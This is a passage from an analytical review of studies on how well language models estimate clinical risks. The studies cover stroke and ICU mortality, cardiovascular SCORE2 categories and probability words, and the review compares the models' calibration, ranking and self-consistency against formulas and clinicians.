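The ranking is useful, because patients with a stated risk below 50% were very unlikely to die, but the percentages are far too high. Even if everyone in the first row had a stated risk of 0% and everyone else had the lowest figure in their row, the average stated risk would be 40%, twice the real mortality. More than half of the patients with a stated risk of at least 86% survived, yet a family that heard that figure would think the case nearly hopeless.

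The researchers' prompts may have contributed. They described the number as a "relative" likelihood of death, which a model could interpret as a request for a score instead of a true risk. The researchers also submitted all 435 patients in a single table, so the estimate for one patient may have depended on the others. When the prompt included example patients, all of whom had died, 62% of the survivors received an estimated risk of 50% or more, compared with 44% under the plainest prompt. The share was 35% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

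GPT-4 also overestimated the risk of death after ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery to the brain. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025) took the notes and scan reports of 100 emergency patients in Haifa, ran each case five times and averaged the stated risks of death within 90 days. The average was 55.1% for the 13 patients who died and 31.5% for the 87 who survived. These estimates ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the paper presents them as a success, but the two averages imply a mean stated risk of about 35% in a group where 13% died.

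Most of the overestimation was in patients at low risk. Of the 25 patients with the highest stated risks, all about 41% or more, 10 (40%) died. The other 75 must have had an average stated risk of around 30%, but only 3 (4%) died.

GPT-4's Brier score must have been worse than that of forecasting 13% for every patient, which scores 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113. If GPT-4 had given exactly 55.1% to every patient who died and exactly 31.5% to every survivor, its score would also have been 0.13 × 0.449² + 0.87 × 0.315² = 0.113. Any variation within the two groups makes its score worse, and there was some, because 15 of the survivors were among the 25 patients it gave the highest risks.

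On the same patients, two published formulas for predicting death after stroke had lower AUROCs than GPT-4, 0.70 for PRACTICE and 0.77 for PREMISE. With 13 deaths, only the difference between GPT-4 and PRACTICE was statistically significant. PRACTICE was developed for patients whose clots had been removed through a catheter, a treatment that only 42 of these 100 patients received, so most of them were outside the group it was meant for.

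Shmilovitch and colleagues also had a stroke specialist read GPT-4's explanations in the 20 cases where the specialist and GPT-4 disagreed about treatment. In three cases, the specialist then agreed with GPT-4. In another, GPT-4 had attributed weakness on the right side of the body to a narrowed artery on the right side of the brain, although each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body. The researchers acknowledge that this review tested whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful. They did not review GPT-4's explanations for its mortality figures in this way.

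### Risks of disability that are too low

Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, found that language models underestimated the risk of a poor outcome. Dividing the percentages by two or three, which might correct a model that is too pessimistic about stroke, would make this error worse. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 175 patients who arrived at a hospital in Kumamoto, Japan, with bleeding inside the brain. The models received about 41 routine facts and measurements and a few CT images, then gave a brief explanation followed by the probability of a poor outcome, defined as death or at least moderate disability at discharge. Of the 175 patients, 139 (79.4%) had a poor outcome.

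The comparison included FUNC, an established score based on the patient's age, level of consciousness, earlier cognitive decline, and the size and location of the bleed. It also included a classifier trained on 352 earlier patients from the same hospital. The scaled Brier score in the table is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a constant forecast of 79.4% for every patient, so 0 means the model did no better than that forecast.

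| Method | AUROC | Scaled Brier score | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNC score | 0.80 | – | – |
| Trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.23 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 46% |

GPT-5 ranked patients as well as the trained classifier did, and at least as well as FUNC. FUNC was at a disadvantage because it predicts independence after 90 days but was tested on the outcome at discharge. GPT-5's stated risks were too low, and its best cut-off was far below the base rate. Its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's, about 0.19 against 0.16. The 95% interval for its scaled score was −0.58 to 0.10, so it may have done slightly better than the constant forecast.

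The low estimates would matter if the hospital used them to decide whose transfer to another institution to start planning early. In a net benefit calculation with a 50% cut-off, one needless plan cancels one useful plan. Planning a transfer for everybody scores 0.794 − 0.206 = 0.59. Following GPT-5 scored 0.50, so the hospital would have done better to plan for everybody. At a cut-off of 80%, GPT-5 did better than planning for everybody, but not as well as GPT-4.1.

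A likely cause is that GPT-5 lacked information about how common a poor outcome was by this definition. Many patients still need help on the day they leave hospital, even if they recover later, but "poor functional outcome" suggests something more serious. A correction that halved GPT-4's risk estimates in Haifa would have made GPT-5's less accurate in Kumamoto, so any recalibration has to use outcomes of the same kind, from similar patients.

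Matsumoto and colleagues also added the trained classifier's prediction to the prompt. GPT-5's AUROC rose to 0.87 and its scaled Brier score to 0.19, still below the 0.23 for the classifier alone. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 was partly anchoring on the classifier's prediction.

Without the CT images, GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79, but the images were also the main source of its confident mistakes. In one patient, it apparently mistook harmless calcium deposits for blood in the brain's fluid-filled spaces and gave a high risk, but the patient left hospital with no significant disability. In another, movement during the scan had blurred a large bleed in the brainstem, and GPT-5 gave a low risk to a patient who died. A technologist had selected the relevant images beforehand, so errors of this kind might be more common if an emergency doctor chose them in a hurry.

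### Models released since

GPT-5.5 appears to be the newest general model tested against specialists on stroke risks. Work on other diseases gives some idea of whether its successors do better. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol to estimate how long patients with five types of cancer would live, using records from two American sources. For several cancers, its average error was within 10% of that of a statistical model trained on such patients. The comparison is less impressive where both models made large errors. For prostate cancer in one of the two groups, GPT-5.6-Sol was off by 5.5 years on average and the trained model by 6.6.

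GPT-5.6 ranked patients less well than the trained model for every cancer in both groups. In the same prostate patients, it put 75% of comparable pairs in the right order, against 82% for the trained model. It also underestimated survival, increasingly so at longer horizons, and its predictions were therefore too pessimistic, as in the stroke studies. The paper is inconsistent about calibration. According to its results section, GPT-5.6 failed the calibration test for every cancer, but according to its discussion, it passed for two cancers in one of the groups.

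*MedJev* reports a much larger error from October 2026. The decision model's stated risk of death in hospital averaged 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died.

*Large Language Models Versus Clinicians in Predicting Recovery*, from November, compared three language models with three specialists at predicting who would recover from sudden hearing loss. Each model was correct for 70% of the 30 patients, and the specialists were correct for 60%, 77% and 87%. Since 21 of the 30 recovered poorly, predicting a poor recovery for everyone would also have been correct for 70%.

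## Ten-year cardiovascular risk: when the percentage and the words disagree

Nobody can say what the right percentage was for any one of the stroke patients in Antalya or Haifa. But European doctors have an agreed formula, SCORE2, for a healthy person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It may be wrong about a given person, but it gives a definite number to compare with a language model's answer.

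SCORE2 predicts the chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease in people aged 40 to 69, using their age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. According to the European Society of Cardiology, its developers used data on more than 670,000 people in 13 countries, then adjusted the results to the disease rates of four groups of countries. The Society's 2021 guidelines turn the percentage into a category, which helps a doctor decide how intensively to treat.

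| Category | Under 50 | 50 to 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | below 2.5% | below 5% |
| High | 2.5% to below 7.5% | 5% to below 10% |
| Very high | 7.5% or more | 10% or more |

A ten-year risk of 8% counts as very high for a woman of 45 but high for a woman of 55. The cut-offs are lower for younger people because they gain more from lifelong treatment. If the cut-offs were applied strictly, a woman whose risk stayed at 8% would move down a category on her fiftieth birthday, so the Society recommends some flexibility around that age.

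A different guideline can give the same percentage a third label. The European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP*, which summarises a later European update on cholesterol treatment, gives cut-offs of 2%, 10% and 20% at every age, which put both women at moderate risk. A reply of "8%, moderate risk" is therefore inconsistent under one European guideline but not under another.

### Eleven models and thirty invented patients

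*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models against the 2021 guidelines. A senior cardiologist wrote short notes on 30 invented outpatients, and each model read every note once in Portuguese and once in English. SCORE2 applied to 20 of the patients. The other ten had conditions such as diabetes or existing heart disease, for which the guidelines assign a category without calculation.

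In a single reply, the model had to list the patient's risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, state the ten-year risk if it did, assign a category and briefly justify it. The prompt didn't include the formula or the cut-offs, so the model had to recall both from training. Three other cardiologists agreed on the correct answers.

All the models were very good at finding the main risk factors. Their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a fact or invents one, were between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. They scored lower (0.58 to 0.82) on other findings that can change a patient's risk, such as a family history of early heart disease.

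The categories were much less accurate. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the cardiologists by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a mistake of two categories four times as much as a mistake of one. GPT-4o did best, with a kappa of 0.69 and the right category in 67% of its replies. GPT-5 Nano did worst, with 0.40 and 42%. Answering "high" for every patient would have been right 43% of the time, though with a kappa of zero. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

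Eight doctors also classified the patients, using the Portuguese notes. Their pooled kappa was 0.52, a level that the paper's title says the models "approach". According to the text, five models reached 0.52 or higher, but the table shows eight. The pooled figure describes a typical doctor poorly because individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The best doctor scored far higher than every model. Six models confused low-to-moderate risk with very high risk at least once, which no doctor did.

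### How often the number contradicted the category

Ferreira Santos and colleagues then checked whether each percentage fell in the category the model gave with it. They report agreement of 37.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 75% for GPT-4o and 85.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They call 85.0% the maximum, but their table lists 85.7% for GPT-5.

The lowest figure, 37.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is probably a counting error. Only 18 of the model's 40 replies about patients to whom SCORE2 applied included a percentage. The other 22 wrongly treated the formula as inapplicable, so they had no percentage to compare with the category. The published figure is 15 matches out of all 40 replies. The researchers appear to have counted missing percentages as contradictions, although their own definition excludes such replies. Among the 18 replies with a percentage, 15 matches would be 83%.

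The table shows the same correction for seven of the models. The correction assumes that every reply counted as a match contained a percentage. The last two columns give the kappa for agreement with the cardiologists on the same 20 patients, first for the category the model chose and then for the category the researchers calculated from the facts the model had extracted.

| Model | Replies with a percentage | Matching category | Published agreement | Corrected agreement | Kappa, model's category | Kappa, calculated category |
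|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 25 | 62.5% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 30 | 85.7% | 91% | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 34 | 85.0% | 89% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 37.5% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 30 | 75.0% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 68% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 31 | 18 | 58.1% | 58% | 0.15 | 0.87 |

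After this correction, agreement for the eleven models ranges from 58% to 93%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave a percentage every time, so its ten contradictions in 40 replies are real. Claude's main fault was refusing to use the formula, sometimes citing conditions that the guidelines do not list as exceptions.

Some contradictions may come from outdated cut-offs. The 2016 guidelines used 5% and 10% at all ages, with an older formula that predicted only deaths. A model that applied those cut-offs to the 45-year-old would call her 8% risk "high" instead of "very high", and a 3% risk "low to moderate" instead of "high". Both errors underestimate the risk, as did most of the models' errors. If outdated cut-offs are the cause, the contradictions should occur mostly in patients under 50.

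A model might also have changed the category on purpose. About half of the patients had a risk-modifying finding, such as sleep apnoea or calcium in the coronary arteries, and the guidelines allow a doctor to consider these, especially when the percentage is close to a cut-off. So "4.8%, high risk" could be a considered judgement about a 55-year-old. But the cardiologists can't have made many such adjustments, because the formula and cut-offs alone reproduced their categories almost perfectly.

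### Where the error arises

To get the calculated categories, the researchers applied the published formula in a spreadsheet to the age, blood pressure and other values that each model had extracted, then applied the cut-offs by rule. This raised kappa from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90 across the eleven models. GPT-5 Nano had extracted the formula's inputs as accurately as GPT-4o, but it did far worse than GPT-4o when the models used those inputs themselves instead of relying on the spreadsheet.

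The models had therefore found the facts they needed, and the errors came afterwards. A doctor who checks a reply against the notes may miss these errors, because the age, blood pressure and cholesterol will nearly always be correct and make the reply look reliable even when the percentage is wrong.

The spreadsheet replaced three steps: deciding that SCORE2 applied, calculating the percentage and choosing the category. The models failed at different steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed mainly at the calculation. It usually chose the category that matched its percentage, but its percentages were 3.1 points too low on average, and the "high" band is only 5 points wide. GPT-4o had trouble with both the calculation and the category. Its percentages were off by 2.3 points on average, and a quarter of its categories didn't match them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly failed at deciding that SCORE2 applied.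 Applying the cut-offs by rule to the models' percentages would have shown how much of the error came from the percentages alone.

The kappas of 0.85 to 0.90 are a good test of extraction. The cardiologists used the same formula and cut-offs, so anyone who entered the right values would be expected to agree with them. But the kappas can't show whether people with a stated risk of 8% have heart attacks 8% of the time, because the patients were invented and have no outcomes.

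### Real records are harder to extract from

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, used newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the records of 255 heart patients in Berlin. They asked six models for three established scores and the components of each, then recalculated each score from the components given in the same reply.

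For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke score that adds a few points, every model's total matched its own components in more than 97% of replies. EuroSCORE II, which predicts death after heart surgery, requires a weighted sum of many variables, then a conversion from log-odds to a probability. For five of the six models, the stated percentage exactly matched the components in at most 15.8% of replies. An exact match is a strict standard for a percentage, but most of the models were also far from the correct values. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, although some of its percentages still could not be reproduced from the components it listed.

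If the components a model lists don't produce its stated percentage under the formula it was told to use, the list can't fully explain where the percentage came from, even though it looks like a calculation.

Roeschl and colleagues also found that moving the calculation into code was not enough. They measured agreement with expert reviewers using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The averages over the three scores were:

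- 0.32 when the models did everything themselves
- 0.39 when the models extracted the components with the help of retrieved medical literature and code calculated the score
- 0.78 when experts wrote detailed instructions for the extraction and code calculated the score
- 0.31 for the scores that the treating doctors had recorded

Code did the final calculation in both the second and third methods, so the large difference between them must come from extraction. One of the scores, HAS-BLED, counts high blood pressure only if the systolic value is above 160 mmHg. Models working alone often identified the diagnosis correctly but gave the point even when the patient's blood pressure was well controlled. Extraction was nearly perfect in the SCORE2 study, but its short notes stated most values outright, so extraction may be less accurate on a discharge letter of several pages.

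### What chatbots take "rare" to mean

Risk categories have exact boundaries within a single guideline, but most other words for likelihood in a rationale, such as "unlikely" or "common", do not. Side effects of medicines are an exception. The European Commission defines five frequency terms for them in the official product information. A side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

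In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker report asking four chatbots in March 2025 what percentage each of ten such terms meant. For four of the terms, the table compares the chatbots' answers with the official definitions and with the average of people's interpretations in earlier studies.

| Term | Official meaning | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
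|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

If 10,000 people take a drug, at most about 10 will have a side effect that the leaflet calls rare. The chatbots' average estimate for "rare" was 4.2%, or 420 people. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain the leaflet could decide against a useful medicine as a result.

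Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots are closer to lay readers than to the official definitions. This is fair for "rare" if the figures are compared by ratio, since 4.2% is 42 times the official upper limit but only a little under half the lay figure. It doesn't hold for every model and term. Claude's 16.5% for "common" is much nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the 59% that people gave.

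The official definitions also cover only side effects. If a rationale says that pneumonia is common in patients like this one, "common" has no official definition, and 30% may be a better reading than 5%. Context affected the models' percentages too, with significant changes for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term when the condition was more serious or the question sounded anxious.

These percentages come from prompts that required a number. When the researchers worded questions as an ordinary patient might, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 93.5% of the time and Claude gave none 30.9% of the time. Anxious wording made a reply without a number even more likely, so a worried patient would often have received only a description of the risk in words.

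### From numbers to words and back

A model that explains a risk has to choose the word for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) simulated this with lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, supposedly from another prediction model. Each list was centred between 5% and 95%. Nine language models each described the likelihood ten times per list, choosing from seven terms that ranged from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The contexts included cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

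Consistency was the share of pairs of repeated runs in which a model chose the same term. The score the researchers call calibration measures whether higher probabilities get stronger terms, and it falls when a model leaves some terms unused. A model that always answered "unlikely" would have a consistency of 1 and a calibration score of 0. A model that picked among all seven terms at random would have a calibration score of about 0.5.

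| Model | Consistency | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers were almost perfectly repeatable, but its words were only weakly related to the number. The models scored no better when given the central value directly, so their difficulty was in choosing the word rather than summarising the list. Most of the nine models were small. GPT-5.4, by far the largest commercial one, did not have this difficulty, and its terms were on average within 8 percentage points of the values experts attach to them.

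The models also had to say how certain each prediction was, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this. The low score was partly due to the test. The widest list its formula generated had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" was a defensible description of nearly all the lists. Scoring the answers by the actual spread of the probabilities raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

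In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) instead asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions of likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model uses "possible" to describe a risk estimate of 51%, many readers will think the estimate is lower.

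The researchers then tested whether models could convert their own words back into the original numbers. They gave a model a number and asked for a fitting word, then asked in a separate conversation what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error that would result from answering 50 every time.

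Some error is unavoidable because people and models use a limited number of probability words. If a model has k words spaced evenly over the scale, each covers 100/k points, and a random number in that range is on average a quarter of the range from its middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k points. GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its minimum error was 2.8 points. Its actual error was 5.0 points.

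### Agreement is not an explanation

A model can be consistent in all these ways and still give patients the wrong risk. Suppose it always writes "unlikely" for a 35% risk and reads "unlikely" as 35%. People take "unlikely" to mean about 18%, according to the studies that Jackson and colleagues used, so a patient who sees only the word will be misled. If only 10% of the patients given a 35% risk have the outcome, the number is badly calibrated too, and comparing the model's statements with each other can't reveal that.

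An explanation can support the number even when both address the wrong question. In one run, Petridis and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b what probability "almost certain" stands for. The output was 1%, with the explanation that the exact wording of the prompt would almost never appear in ordinary text.

Contradictions are still worth looking for, because they are easy to find and show that something has gone wrong. If a model gives a 45-year-old a risk of 8% and calls it "high", it did not get the category by applying the 2021 cut-offs to its own number. But if it says "8%, very high", that doesn't show that it did apply them. The reply would look the same whether the model calculated the 8% and looked up the category, or first classed a smoker with high blood pressure as very high risk and then wrote a percentage to match.

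In both studies that asked for explanations, the models probably wrote the explanation after the number, too late to shape it. Ferreira Santos and colleagues listed the justification after the percentage and the category in their instructions, and Petridis and colleagues asked for a "number" field followed by a "reason" field. Asking for explanations still made most models' numbers vary less from run to run. When the number came first, the cause must have been the request itself or reasoning the model did before replying.

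To find out whether a cited finding affected the percentage, a researcher has to change the finding and ask the model again, as in the experiments on children with diabetes.

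## Intensive care mortality: what changes when the model reasons first

Written reasoning can influence a percentage only if the model writes it first, but Jang and colleagues found that reasoning first can make one kind of risk estimate much worse. They found this in a preliminary study for TRIAGE, their method of predicting outcomes in intensive care. The study used the first 48 hours of records for 3,228 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database in which about 13% of patients died in hospital.

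Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, predicted whether each patient would die. In one condition the model had to answer immediately with 0 for survival or 1 for death, and in the other it reasoned in writing first. In both conditions the researchers used the implicit probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer token.

For each patient, Jang and colleagues then recorded the larger of the two probabilities, death or survival, which ranges from 0.5 (undecided) to 1 (certain). These values were spread over the whole range when the models answered immediately, but bunched near 1 when they reasoned first. Jang and colleagues call this bunching risk polarisation. With reasoning, the lowest value from gpt-oss-120b among all 3,228 patients was 0.9998.

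An answer with a probability of 0.9998 should be wrong once in 5,000 times, so gpt-oss-120b should have made fewer than one mistake in the whole group, but it made at least 680. This minimum comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient and used the share of runs predicting death as the risk. The Brier score of that share was 0.211. The error rate of the individual verdicts can't be lower than the Brier score of their average, so at least 21% of the verdicts were wrong. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives at least 52%, although predicting survival for every patient would have been wrong only 13% of the time.

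The study doesn't show how much reasoning worsened ranking or calibration, because it reports no AUROC or calibration error for the implicit probabilities in either condition. Probabilities that are well spread out can still be wrong. AUROC depends only on order, so the difference between 0.9998 and 0.999999 might in principle still rank patients. But a doctor would learn no more from such a number than from a plain yes or no.

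### Where the uncertainty goes

A little probability theory explains the collapse. Once the model has written a rationale, the answer token depends on that rationale as well as on the record. The model's overall probability of predicting death is an average over all the rationales it might have written:

P(death | record) = sum over rationales of P(rationale | record) × P(death | record, rationale)

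Suppose that for one patient, the model writes a rationale predicting death 2 times in 10 and one predicting survival the other 8. The probability of the death token is 0.9999 after a rationale predicting death and 0.0001 after one predicting survival. The average is 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.0001, or about 20%. The model is as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty now lies in which rationale it writes, so a single run gives either 0.9999 or 0.0001.

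The results for the patient for whom gpt-oss-120b wrote two opposite but coherent rationales are consistent with this. The mean implicit probability of death over ten runs was 0.9, as it would be if nine runs gave values near 1 and one gave a value near 0.

Jang and colleagues offer two causes. The first is that the model often states its verdict just before the answer, for instance "Therefore, this patient is likely to die", so the next token only has to repeat it. They used gpt-oss-120b as a judge to count such endings and found them in 71.7% of its own rationales and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

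A closing verdict can't be the whole explanation, because the other 28.3% of gpt-oss-120b's rationales didn't end with one, yet no patient's figure was below 0.9998. The judge was told to count a verdict only if it was in the last sentence, so a rationale that concluded the patient would die and then ended with a remark about the answer format would not have counted. Many of the remaining rationales had probably also reached a verdict earlier in the text.

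The other proposed cause is one-sided use of evidence. Intensive care records commonly contain signs of both recovery and decline, but the models tended to choose an outcome and cite only the findings that supported it. To test this explanation, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide."

The table gives the results for sampled frequencies over ten runs. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well the model ranks patients, with emphasis on those who die. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate. The last row is calculated from the base rate of the full dataset.

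| Model and prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.288 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two-sided | 0.755 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.190 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B, two-sided | 0.708 | 0.201 | 0.575 | 0.507 |
| 13.2% for everyone | 0.500 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.115 |

The added sentence helped a little. It lowered both models' calibration errors and Brier scores and raised their AUPRC, but gpt-oss-120b's AUROC fell slightly. Every Brier score was still far worse than the constant forecast's. Qwen3-14B predicted death far too often with either prompt, so one-sided evidence was evidently not its main problem. If nearly all of its error was overestimation, it predicted death in about 70% of runs.

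The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about the collapse. It measured how often the models predicted death, and the researchers don't say whether the two-sided prompt moved any implicit probability away from 0 or 1. It may not have, because a model can weigh both sides fairly, reach a verdict and still repeat it with a probability of 0.9999.

### Written numbers are coarse

Without reasoning, both models repeated the same few values in their verbalised probabilities. The most common value covered 37.0% of patients for gpt-oss-120b and 32.9% for Qwen3-14B. For gpt-oss-120b, this means at least 14% of all pairs of patients (0.37²) were tied.

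The seven most common written values covered at least three quarters of the patients. Without reasoning, the seven most common implicit probabilities covered only 10.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 14.0% for Qwen3-14B. These finer values aren't necessarily better, since the extra digits may be noise. Jang and colleagues also claim that implicit probabilities rank better, but they rely on Gu and colleagues, who mostly used examination questions.

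These counts come from prompts without reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a written number coarser or finer. A written number does remain usable as a risk estimate after the model reasons. When gpt-oss-120b analysed the MIMIC-III patients in writing and then stated a single probability, that number had an AUROC of 0.766 and a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 0.760 and 0.211 for the sampled frequency from ten runs of the standard prompt.

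The sampled frequency needed about 30 runs to exceed the written number's AUPRC, partly because of chance variation between runs. For a patient with a long-run frequency of 20%, the standard error is 13 percentage points with ten runs and 7 with thirty. One written number is therefore the more practical choice for a hospital that can't read token probabilities, although the written numbers had a calibration error of 0.244 here.

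### How TRIAGE avoids the verdict

TRIAGE keeps the implicit probability and changes the text that comes before it. For each patient it works as follows:

1. A program writes out the record as text, one variable at a time, with the hour and value of each measurement. It leaves out whatever nobody measured.
2. The model writes a rationale for survival, listing only findings that favour survival.
3. It writes a rationale for death in the same way.
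4. It writes the heading "Final Decision" and then immediately a 0 or a 1, with no summary or verdict in between.
5. The program ignores which digit the model chose. It takes the implicit probability of a 1 at that position as the risk.
6. The model repeats the process with the rationale for death first, and the program averages the two risks.

An ordinary model won't reliably stick to this format, so Jang and colleagues trained a small one, Qwen3-4B-Base. A larger model wrote the rationales for the training examples, covering both outcomes for every patient. This was GPT-5.1 for two of the datasets and Kimi K2 Thinking, run on the researchers' own machines, for the three whose terms forbid sending records to outside services. In one request, the larger model had to assume that the patient would die and list the supporting findings. In a separate request, it did the same for survival. It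 could not mention the opposite outcome or invent data, and it had to leave the rationale blank if no findings supported the assumed outcome.

In the first training stage, the small model learns to reproduce both rationales followed by the true outcome. This removes the shortcut that causes polarisation. Every patient has one rationale for predicting death and one for predicting survival, so the model can't infer the outcome from the presence of a rationale for death and has to use the strength of the evidence.

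In the second stage, the model writes its own rationales, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to a better ranking. The log-odds of the stated risk should be at least 1 higher for a patient who died than for each survivor in the same batch, and the penalty is the square of any shortfall. Suppose a patient who died had a stated risk of 40%, which is log-odds of −0.41. That is 0.98 above a survivor at 20% (−1.39), so the penalty is almost zero. But it is 0.81 below a survivor at 60% (+0.41), so the shortfall is 1.81 and the penalty is 1.81², or 3.3.

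This reward depends only on how far apart the patients' predicted risks are, so a model could earn it even if every predicted risk were too high. The answer token therefore has its own training signal, a scoring rule that favours probabilities matching the outcomes.

### What each part of the training achieved

The researchers tested TRIAGE on five datasets, four for predicting death in hospital and one, P19, for predicting the onset of sepsis within six hours. The table covers MIMIC-III and P12, which is a public set of 11,988 intensive care stays. GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b were not trained on the task and stated a probability after reasoning. GPT-5.1 has no MIMIC-III result because of restrictions on sharing records.

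| Method | P12: AUROC | P12: ECE | P12: Brier | MIMIC-III: AUROC | MIMIC-III: ECE | MIMIC-III: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.812 | 0.263 | 0.185 | 0.766 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.839 | 0.085 | 0.103 | – | – | – |
| TRIAGE, first stage only | 0.869 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.864 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| TRIAGE, both stages | 0.873 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.867 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.500 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.115 |

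With both stages, TRIAGE ranks patients well and is well calibrated. Its mean AUROC over the five datasets was 0.873, compared with 0.870 for the best specialised classifier. Its mean AUPRC was 0.574, compared with 0.555 for GRU-D, a 2018 neural network designed for records with many missing values. On sepsis, GRU-D was better, at 0.566 against 0.538. These differences are small, and TRIAGE mainly adds written reasoning. TRIAGE had the best calibration among the methods based on language models, but the calibration results don't include the specialised classifiers.

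Most of the improvement in ranking came from training on outcomes, with or without reasoning. When the researchers trained the same small model on P12 to answer 0 or 1 without a rationale, its AUROC was 0.864. Adding the two rationales raised the AUROC to 0.869, an increase well within the variation between runs, and raised the AUPRC from 0.534 to 0.564. The untrained Qwen3-4B, which reasoned and then stated a number, had an AUROC of 0.697.

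A third version learned to write only the rationale for the outcome that had occurred. Its implicit probabilities collapsed towards 1, and even averaged over ten runs its AUROC was only 0.838. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence against one-sided reasoning. But the rationales in the training data always argued for the correct answer, so the model could learn simply to follow the argument. The collapse therefore resulted from the training design, and it might be milder in a model that hadn't learned from such examples.

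The large improvement in calibration came in the second stage, when the mean ECE over the five datasets fell from 0.180 to 0.038. The researchers credit reinforcement learning, but the proportion of deaths in the batches changed at the same time. In the first stage, half the patients in every batch had died, the same balancing that inflated the logistic regression's risks in the Huangshan students. At a base rate of 13%, this balancing multiplies the odds by more than six. The second stage used the true proportion of deaths. That change alone could account for much of the gain, and a simple recalibration after the first stage might have achieved something similar. The researchers tested neither the change in proportion nor recalibration on its own.

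On P12, GPT-5.1 reasoned first, had no local training and still had a better Brier score than the constant forecast, which is another reason not to blame reasoning in general for poor calibration. On the same patients, TRIAGE without its second stage needed about 5% of the training data, or some 480 patients, to match GPT-5.1's AUPRC. GPT-5.1 did badly on sepsis, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.039 for a constant forecast. The label "sepsis within six hours" applies to only 4% of these patients, and the prompt included no examples from which GPT-5.1 could learn that rate.

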